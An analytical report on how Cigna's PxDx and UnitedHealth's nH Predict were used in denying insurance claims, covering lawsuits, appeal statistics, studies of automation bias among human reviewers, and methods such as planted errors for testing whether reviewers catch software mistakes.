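Cigna describes PxDx differently in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case. The company says it designed PxDx to speed up payment for covered services, and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before agreeing to refuse it. It says they could work efficiently because the policy already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not provide another.

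In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna also stresses that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna refuses a claim. One reason is that most of Cigna's contracts with in-network doctors don't let them bill the patient for the difference.

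The point about timing is fair, and the timing makes a PxDx refusal less dangerous than a refusal of nursing care to someone still in hospital. The argument about coverage policies also has some force, because if a policy is sound and the codes are complete, comparing them takes almost no medical judgment. But a doctor can't read a procedure, a diagnosis and a policy in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported figure is right, Cigna's description of what its doctors did is wrong for most claims.

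Codes can also leave out the reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the refusal seven months after the test. The case shows that an overturn rate based only on an insurer's own appeals can miss mistakes that the insurer repeats, though it can't show how often PxDx was wrong.

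Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the promise did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

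California law also allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care on medical grounds. The judge found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, relying here on their allegation that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, too little time even to oversee the algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the doctors were that fast.

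Cigna had argued that federal employee-benefits law overrides the California claim. The judge disagreed, partly because the state rule changes what insurers and customers can agree to. Californians can no longer choose a lower premium in exchange for letting someone or something other than a licensed professional decide medical necessity. The judge therefore treated the state's requirement as a limit on one form of price competition.

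Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms entitling them to the money. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal generates a particular letter and that no such letters existed for them. The three had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually can't tell from a refusal how the insurer reached it, so cases like this depend heavily on the insurer's own records.

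Those records are now coming out. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case. The plaintiffs there are sharing depositions with the plaintiffs in *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a Connecticut case with similar allegations, so that each Cigna witness testifies only once. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29, 2026, to represent everyone affected, that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027, and that both sides file any remaining motions by May 17. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A decision on how long Cigna's doctors took may therefore come more than five years after the refusals.

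### What appeals reveal about nursing-facility refusals

Regulators often know more about appeals than about review times, because appeals leave a formal record. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) uses appeals to examine requests for skilled nursing facilities made to 19 insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed, these insurers had 29.3 million members in total.

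The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the ones appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that makes 120 refusals, of which about 98 were never appealed and about 21 were overturned.

Appeals therefore reversed about 17.1% of all refusals (18% × 95%). The total share reversed may be higher, because insurers can also reopen a refusal without an appeal. The share of refusals that were wrong depends mostly on the ones nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and 5% of the unappealed refusals were also wrong, the overall error rate would be about 21%. If half of the unappealed refusals were wrong, it would be about 58%, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 95%.

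Hospitals may appeal only the refusals they are confident of overturning, in which case most of the others would be justified. But patients who are very sick or have nobody to help them may abandon a strong case. Patients waiting in hospital may also accept a worse arrangement before an appeal is decided. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, insurers took six days on average to decide these appeals, and 17% of decisions took ten days or more.

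Overturn rates are especially misleading for comparing one kind of care with another. The table adds figures that KFF drew from a companion inspector general's report on two kinds of facility that provide more intensive care, and annual figures for all services from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

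| Type of request | Share refused | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% |
| Long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% |
| All Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | Under 8% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

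Appeals reversed about 84 refusals for every 1,000 requests for long-term acute care hospitals, compared with about 21 for every 1,000 requests for nursing facilities. The hospital figure is higher because insurers refused a much larger share of those requests. Appeals reversed fairly similar shares of the refusals, 13% for hospitals and 17% for nursing facilities. Judged only by the overturn rate, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, insurers would look far worse on nursing facilities than on hospitals.

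### Why an insurer reverses its own refusal

A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first reviewer made a mistake. Suppose a hospital asks for a nursing-facility stay for a man with a broken hip but leaves out the physical therapist's notes. The insurer can't see that he needs daily therapy and refuses. On appeal the hospital sends the notes, and the insurer approves the stay. Both decisions may have been reasonable given the documents each reviewer had. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this kind of argument about the June 2026 reports. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, says AHIP pointed to missing documentation and other administrative reasons for refusals. It also quotes AHIP's complaint that the reports ignore concerns about the cost and quality of post-acute care.

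However, missing documents don't always excuse the insurer. It may have asked for papers it didn't need, or refused when a phone call would have produced the notes. To tell these cases apart, an examiner needs to know what information the first reviewer had, what arrived later and whether it changed the decision.

KFF suggests another explanation for a high overturn rate. A plan's star rating, the government's published score for its quality, can fall if the insurer upholds a refusal and the independent contractor then reverses it. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to give in to the people who do appeal. The overturn rate would then reflect the insurer's wish to avoid outside scrutiny, and could be high even if many of the original refusals were defensible.

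Changes in procedure can also affect appeal and overturn rates. Hospital doctors have often been able to call an insurer's doctor and argue for a reversal before filing an appeal. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reports that insurers are replacing these calls with discussions that can't reverse a refusal. Disputes that once ended with a phone call may now become formal appeals, which would raise the appeal rate and perhaps the overturn rate even if the first reviews were no worse. An insurer could lower both rates by reopening its weakest refusals before anyone appealed.

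### Comparing naviHealth with other reviewers

Insurers can review nursing-facility requests themselves or hire a contractor. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict algorithm, processed half of the requests in the inspector general's study. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work in-house and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Based on these figures, the inspector general raised concerns about how well insurers train and supervise their contractors.

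The published comparison doesn't adjust for differences between patients, which may matter a great deal. Insurers and contractors refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, but 11% for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, the insurers' reasons included that these residents could get some nursing and therapy where they already lived, and that some were too impaired to benefit from daily therapy. A contractor that handled a larger share of these residents would have a higher refusal rate even if it applied the same standards as the others.

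The published percentages allow a rough test of this explanation. Nursing-home residents must have made about 3.4% of the requests for rates of 40% and 11% to average 12%. If naviHealth had handled all of these, they would have been about 7% of its caseload, and at the average rates it would have refused about 13% of requests. This extreme assumption accounts for much, but not all, of the gap in refusal rates between naviHealth and in-house review. The percentages are rounded, though, and patients also differ in age, diagnosis and how well they can walk. A fair comparison of refusal rates would match patients on these features.

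The refusal rates also can't show how much of the difference comes from software. NaviHealth uses an algorithm, but it also has its own staff, procedures and contracts with insurers. LeadingAge goes further than the evidence when it treats the 97% overturn rate as an algorithm's error rate. The rate covers only appealed refusals, and it doesn't separate software errors from reviewer errors or late documents.

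### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that critics of UnitedHealth often attribute to nH Predict is an overturn rate, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. A lawsuit over the tool's use in refusing post-acute care made the figure prominent. If patients appealed 18% of refusals, as in the inspector general's study, and won 90% of the time, their appeals would have reversed 16.2% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 16% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

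In newer figures reported by Becker's, UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the nursing-facility refusals that patients appealed in June 2024. The company probably gives in to almost anyone who appeals, or people appeal mainly when they have strong cases, or both. That is more plausible than reading the figure as an error rate, which would mean that UnitedHealth was wrong practically every time it refused a nursing-facility stay.

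This doesn't clear UnitedHealth. If it reverses nearly every refusal that someone appeals, whether a patient gets care depends largely on whether anyone appeals for him. Some of the patients who didn't appeal probably had equally good cases. The 99.7% figure is a strong reason to examine the unappealed refusals, but it doesn't show what an examination would find.

### Reading a sample of refusals again

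The most direct way to estimate the error rate is to have independent experts review the files for a random sample of refusals, whether or not they were appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) did this with 250 prior authorization requests and 250 payment requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused during one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and physicians examined the medical records for some. The study found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error on that figure would be about four percentage points.

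The same study is relevant to the argument about missing documents. Insurers had refused some requests that met Medicare's rules because the requests lacked documents that weren't needed, and others because the insurers applied clinical criteria that aren't in those rules.

Appeal counts can miss many wrongful refusals. KFF reports that patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals in 2019. Even if they had won every appeal, the share reversed would have been little more than half the 13% of refused requests that the inspector general's experts judged to meet the rules. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different insurers and periods. But it suggests that many wrongful refusals were never appealed, and that the error rate across all services was far below the overturn rates of 80% or more that critics quote.

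According to LeadingAge, the inspector general now plans to read a sample of case files on post-acute care and examine how insurers review requests for it. The sample could show how often insurers wrongly refuse nursing-facility care, including in cases nobody appealed. The office would also need the insurers' computer logs to find out how much review each refusal received, because a medical file doesn't record how long anyone spent reading it.

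## Testing whether reviewers catch the software's errors

A computer log can show that a reviewer kept a file open for ten minutes, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. Even a reviewer who spends that time working on the case may contribute nothing to the decision.

One reason is automation bias, a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. An insurer also makes correction take extra effort if its reviewers can accept a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it.

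Reviewers may also check less when errors are rare, and may lose skill when they rely on the software. Sometimes the evidence is missing from the file or the screen shows only the software's summary, so reading more slowly won't help.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Overseers must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognize a problem, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. In the study's small workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

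### Giving doctors wrong advice

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give professionals wrong advice on cases with known answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

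More recent experiments have found smaller effects. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants chose to look at the advice.

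In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. Each clinician first worked without AI. Some then saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For others, the system replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table compares their decisions on the conditions the AI got wrong.

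| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice brought unneeded treatments back to the normal level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments more often than normal. They may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition when the AI gave no advice about it. So an insurer that hides its software's doubtful recommendations can't assume its reviewers will decide as they would without the software.

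Seeing wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points, compared with 10 points for physicians. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether this gap could be due to chance. But the gap suggests that an insurer that moves reviews to less qualified staff may miss more of the software's mistakes, which a count of reviews wouldn't show.

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is more reassuring. In 560 assessments with AI advice, experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times (about 7%), and the advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled experts. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

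### Bankers who overrode good and bad advice alike

A reviewer can often disagree with the software without catching its errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The bankers' applicants had earlier played a game in which they received money, invested it and decided how much to repay. The bankers' pay depended on those repayments.

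Some participants had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Both groups followed their AI equally, and not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

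The advice still influenced them. Participants without AI tended to favor women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the discriminatory AI tended to favor men. So the professionals disregarded much of the advice without screening out the discriminatory part. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The game differs greatly from real underwriting, since the bankers saw six facts about each applicant and had no file to read. But it shows why a high override rate is weak evidence of good review, since reviewers help only if they override wrong outputs more often than right ones.

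### College admissions officers who were hardly swayed

Automation bias is weaker in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly.

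The largest recent field experiment also found that reviewers deferred little to the software. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective US university on 19,545 applications. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on different years of data. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officer saw. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%.

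Among those applicants, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. It also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, as it should have if officers were relying on the score.

This is good evidence that experienced professionals don't automatically follow a number on a screen. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would be a quarter of the admission rate in this group. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences.

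The experiment didn't test whether officers catch errors, because neither score was known to be wrong and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. An officer who ignored every score would have produced the same result, but would also have missed any useful warning in the scores.

The conditions also differ from those in much of claims and credit work. The university used the score only as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, not to admit or reject anyone. Officers also had recommendation letters that were not given to the models. A loan officer with a full file and real discretion over a borderline application is in a similar position, but a doctor who receives a batch of proposed refusals to sign is not. Lee and colleagues warn that results may differ where institutions reward compliance with the software.

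Other research they cite is mixed. In laboratory work in 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores, but were lenient to young defendants with high scores and relied on the scores less over time. Child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But in an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A firm can't tell from these studies which group its own reviewers resemble.

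### Flagging uncertain cases to a lender

Some designs try to direct attention to the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyze one they call selective friction. The lender always sees the model's prediction, but a yellow flag appears when the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

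Here p is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant is low risk. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives even odds. With a threshold of 0.9, every applicant whose p is between about 32% and 68% is flagged.

This works if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to be low risk, as in the paper's example. But if a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, its closest decisions are those near 10%, where H is only 0.47, so the flags would miss them. That lender would do better to flag applicants near its own cut-off.

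A flagged case can end in four ways. Suppose software flags 100 applicants and proposes to approve 50 and refuse 50, and 60% of its proposals in each group are correct. A loan officer overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random and follows it in the other 80.

| Software proposes | Officer decides | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Approve | Refuse | 10 | 6 | 4 |
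| Approve | Approve | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Refuse | Approve | 10 | 4 | 6 |

When the software and the officer both refuse, 16 people who would have repaid don't get loans. The decision looks the same whether the officer thought hard about the flag or ignored it. When both approve, 16 borrowers later default, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrowers worse off than if they had been refused.

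An officer's override can do harm when she refuses someone the software would have approved. Here, six good borrowers lose their loans this way. The officer may have had information that the model lacked, but she may also have treated the flag as a reason to refuse, or acted on prejudice. If these overrides fall mostly on one ethnic group, human review adds discrimination that wasn't in the software's proposal. The risk is realistic, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

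People who defend human review usually have in mind the opposite override, in which the officer approves an applicant the software would have refused. Here she approves four such applicants who repay and six who default. Counting both kinds of override, the lender makes 28 good loans and 22 bad ones, while the software alone would have made 30 good and 20 bad. Her overrides improve the total only if more than half of them are right.

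Sargeant and colleagues argue that the flag's value depends on training, workplace culture and how often it appears, because reviewers stop noticing a frequent warning. Their analysis is conceptual, so they identify the outcomes to measure but don't estimate how common each one is. A lender can't fill in the whole table from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

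### Inserting known errors into the queue

A firm or an examiner can avoid that problem by giving reviewers cases with answers already known. Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors as a way to pay reviewers for vigilance. The same method can measure how many errors they catch, and the Pakistani trial offers a model for the design. Adapted to claims or lending, the test could work as follows:

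1. Take closed cases where the right outcome is clear, such as refusals an insurer reversed without receiving new documents, or loan applications with verified incomes.
2. Attach a wrong software output to each, and make sure the file contains enough evidence to expose the mistake.
3. Prepare an equal number of cases in which the software's refusal is correct.
4. Disguise all of them as new cases and assign them at random to reviewers and days, without telling the reviewers or their managers which they are.
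5. Record each decision, the reviewer's caseload that day and the time she spent, and intercept the result before it reaches a customer.

The errors should include both wrong facts, such as a misread income, and wrong reasoning, such as a misapplied coverage rule. *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, reports that how a lender explains a credit decision affects people's ability to spot errors, and that the effect depends on the type of error. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the AI had used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic. The participants were consumers rather than professional reviewers, but a firm could easily find that its own screens help reviewers catch one type of error and make the other harder to catch.

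Suppose an insurer inserts 200 wrong refusals and its reviewers catch 60, a catch rate of 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. Even at the top of that range, reviewers miss nearly two-thirds of the errors.

That interval is calculated as if the 200 results were independent, although some reviewers are more careful than others. If ten reviewers handled 20 inserted errors each, and results from the same reviewer had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 19% to 41%. Spreading the 200 errors over more reviewers would narrow it.

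The 60 catches are evidence that reviewers can recognize errors only if they reversed correct refusals less often. If they also reversed 60 of the 200 correct refusals, they were no better than chance at telling wrong refusals from correct ones. If they reversed only ten, they were recognizing errors, though not many.

Next, the insurer can compare caseloads, which it must assign at random for the comparison to be fair. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 100 errors they receive on days with 20 files, and 20 of the 100 they receive on days with 60. The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32 if the results are independent, so the heavier caseload very likely makes reviewers miss more errors.

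Time per case is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who notices something odd will slow down to investigate it. Longer reviews would then contain more catches even if extra time didn't help anyone notice errors. Randomly varying the time available would show whether extra time helps.

How high the catch rate needs to be depends on how often the software is wrong. If 15% of its proposed refusals are wrong, as in the earlier claims example, and reviewers catch 30% of those, about 11% of the refusals that go out are still wrong. To bring that down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 70%. An examiner could reasonably call the review effective if the whole confidence interval lies above 70%, reviewers seldom reverse correct refusals, and the catch rate holds on the busiest days. In a test with 200 errors, reviewers would have to catch at least 152 for the interval to lie above 70%.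 The 5% limit is a policy choice, and the examiner should set it before seeing the results.

With more accurate software, a poor catch rate might be enough. If only 6% of proposed refusals were wrong, reviewers would need to catch about 18% of the errors to meet the same limit, and catching 60 out of 200 would pass. The refusals would then be acceptable mainly because the software was accurate, so the insurer shouldn't present them as proof that its reviewers were effective.

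The test can overstate how well reviewers catch errors in two ways. Inserted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and if they are frequent, reviewers will start looking for them. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in the group that received flawed advice contained errors, far more than a reviewer would see with good software. An insurer could instead spread 200 errors over 20,000 ordinary cases, adding only one error per hundred files. Repeating the test each year with new errors of similar difficulty could reveal a gradual loss of skill, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't detect.

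## Looking for pressure on reviewers to follow the software

A reviewer who notices that the software is wrong may still go along with it if her bonus depends on matching its figure, or if a colleague lost her job after disagreeing with it. An examiner who looked only at caseloads and computer logs would miss this pressure.

In the best-documented dispute over such pressure, patients allege in a lawsuit that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, made its staff follow the nH Predict algorithm. UnitedHealth denies this, and its managers have described the company's procedures under oath. Senate staff have separately published the company's refusal rates and described the minutes of its internal meetings. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

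### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but the court papers still use the old name.

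Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, describes nH Predict in a sworn declaration that accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The software uses data from past stays in skilled nursing facilities to produce a report on each new patient. The report estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will receive and how much function she may regain. It also covers her risk of returning to hospital, the help she will need after discharge and where similar patients went next.

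Suppose an 82-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after surgery on a broken hip. The simplest version of such a model would find past patients of similar age, diagnosis and mobility and average their stays. If the average was 17 days, her report would project a 17-day stay. The real model may be more elaborate, and a judge has ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to give the plaintiffs its data, rules or source code.

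A projection like this can be right on average but wrong for many patients, since some of the similar patients may have stayed 10 days and others 30. It also reflects how long past patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. If insurers ended some of those stays too early, the model could project stays that are too short for later patients.

Medicare covers a patient who needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and who, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient in a nursing facility, regardless of how long other patients stayed. If the woman still meets those conditions on day 18, the insurer must keep paying, whatever the software projected.

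The estimate does have a legitimate use. Druga says it helps staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. A patient who goes home on day 17 is safer if staff start organizing her care on day 5.

### Who sees the estimate and who signs the refusal

NaviHealth employs about 460 nurses and therapists to review requests for admission, and about 1,500 care coordinators to follow patients during their stays. Both groups can approve care but not refuse it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician. Dr. Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, says there are about 122 of them in full-time equivalents, and that each reviews the patient's clinical information individually before deciding.

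Whether 122 physicians have enough time for this depends on how many cases they receive. If each spent eight hours a day on reviews, they could give each case about 29 minutes at 2,000 referrals per working day, but less than six minutes at 10,000.

Care coordinators see the nH Predict estimate, and the nursing facility, the patient and her family may see it too. Medical directors may also have seen it, because from 2019 until May 2023 the staff who reviewed admission requests ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. Druga doesn't say whether the medical directors read these reports or why naviHealth stopped running them.

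UnitedHealth Group's lawyers state that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to refuse requests for admission, and they cite Druga's declaration for this. But the paragraph they cite doesn't contain that statement. Druga swears, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care, and that only medical directors refuse care on medical grounds, applying Medicare's criteria. The lawyers may be right about earlier years, but Druga's declaration doesn't establish it.

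The estimate can also influence a refusal even if no physician sees it. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although Druga says the final choice is theirs. Suppose two women are recovering at the same pace, but the software projects discharge after 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator reviews each woman two days before her projected discharge, the first could lose coverage a week before anyone considers ending the second's.

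A medical director who applied the rules correctly would approve both women for as long as they needed daily care. But any review can be mistaken. If each review wrongly ends coverage 5% of the time, a patient's risk of wrongly losing coverage is about 10% over two reviews and about 19% over four.

Coordinators also decide which patients a medical director considers. Suppose medical directors refuse coverage in 60% of the cases they receive. If coordinators refer 10 of every 100 patients, six lose coverage, but if pressure from managers leads coordinators to refer 30, up to 18 do. Pressure on coordinators can therefore raise the number of refusals even if medical directors are entirely free to disagree with the software.

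### The reported 1% target

STAT, a US health news outlet, reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth had set a target for that year of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. The target's effect depends heavily on whether managers apply it to individual patients, to each coordinator's average or to the whole company.

Suppose the software projects 20 days for every patient and is right on average, but actual stays vary with a standard deviation of 8 days. One percent of 20 days is about five hours, so an individual patient would meet the target only by leaving on the projected day. If stays follow a normal distribution, about one patient in 20 would do so by chance.

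If the target applies to a coordinator's average over 200 patients, the standard error of that average is 8/√200, or about 0.57 days, and the target allows a difference of 0.2 days. A coordinator who ignored the target and made every decision correctly would meet it only about 28% of the time. In a year when her patients stayed half a day longer than projected on average, she would be 100 days over. To get within 1%, she would have to remove 60 of those days, for instance by getting 12 patients discharged five days early.

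If the target applies to the average of 20,000 patients, chance variation almost disappears. If the model was also accurate, the company would meet the target nearly every time without changing anyone's care, so the target could simply be a check on the company's forecasts. The 1% figure is therefore strong evidence of pressure only if managers held individual coordinators or small teams to it.

### The patients' allegations and UnitedHealth's denial

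The patients allege more than the target STAT reported. In Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers say that UnitedHealth calls nH Predict's outputs recommendations but does not let employees depart from them, and disciplines or dismisses those who do. UnitedHealth denies each of these allegations.

Riebel and colleagues also describe the eight patients named in the case. UnitedHealthcare ended coverage for seven of them across ten nursing or rehabilitation stays, each time within about 19 days. It refused the eighth, William Hull, any nursing-facility care. The lawyers call these stories "remarkably similar" and argue that the similarity points to nH Predict.

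The similarity is weak evidence, because the lawyers chose these patients and many ordinary stays end within three weeks. Comparing the date of each refusal with the software's projection for that patient would be more informative. If coverage usually ended within a day of the projection, even for patients whose therapy notes show slower progress than expected, the projection was probably driving the decisions. If the refusals instead followed changes in the patients' condition, some would fall well before the projected date and others well after.

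This comparison needs the therapy notes because an accurate model would also produce projections close to the actual discharge dates. The most useful cases are those where the notes conflict with the projection.

### What the Senate staff found in UnitedHealthcare's documents

UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the October 2024 report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022.

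During the same period, UnitedHealthcare was trying to automate parts of its review. In April 2021, an internal committee approved a tool called Machine Assisted Prior Authorization. Staff told the committee that the tool had cut average review time by six to ten minutes in testing, and that a nurse or doctor would still have to verify that the main evidence was acceptable.

How much that saving matters depends on how long reviews took before. Cutting ten minutes from a 45-minute review might remove only the search for documents, but cutting ten from a 15-minute review would leave little time to consider them. Even when only clerical work is cut, review can weaken if the tool chooses what the reviewer reads, because she may confirm that the evidence on her screen is acceptable without learning what the tool left out.

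In early 2021, the company also tested what it called an auto authorization model. The minutes record "faster handle times" and a higher refusal rate. The explanation given for the higher rate was "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning evidence against approval that the first reviewers had overlooked. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

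The company's explanation is plausible. Reviewers sometimes approve or refuse wrongly, and software that searches a long medical record may well find a note that a tired nurse missed. But a tool that looks mainly for evidence against approval will tend to increase refusals, even if the first reviewers were just as likely to miss evidence in the patient's favor.

Independent physicians could test the explanation by reading the disputed cases without knowing how the company had reached its decisions. Suppose reviewers refused 110 of 1,000 requests at first, then the same 110 and 30 more when they used the model. If the physicians agreed with 27 of the 30 extra refusals, the model was mostly correcting mistaken approvals. If they agreed with only 12, it was mostly producing wrongful refusals. The physicians should also read a sample of the original 110 to see whether the model had missed mistakes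 that hurt patients.

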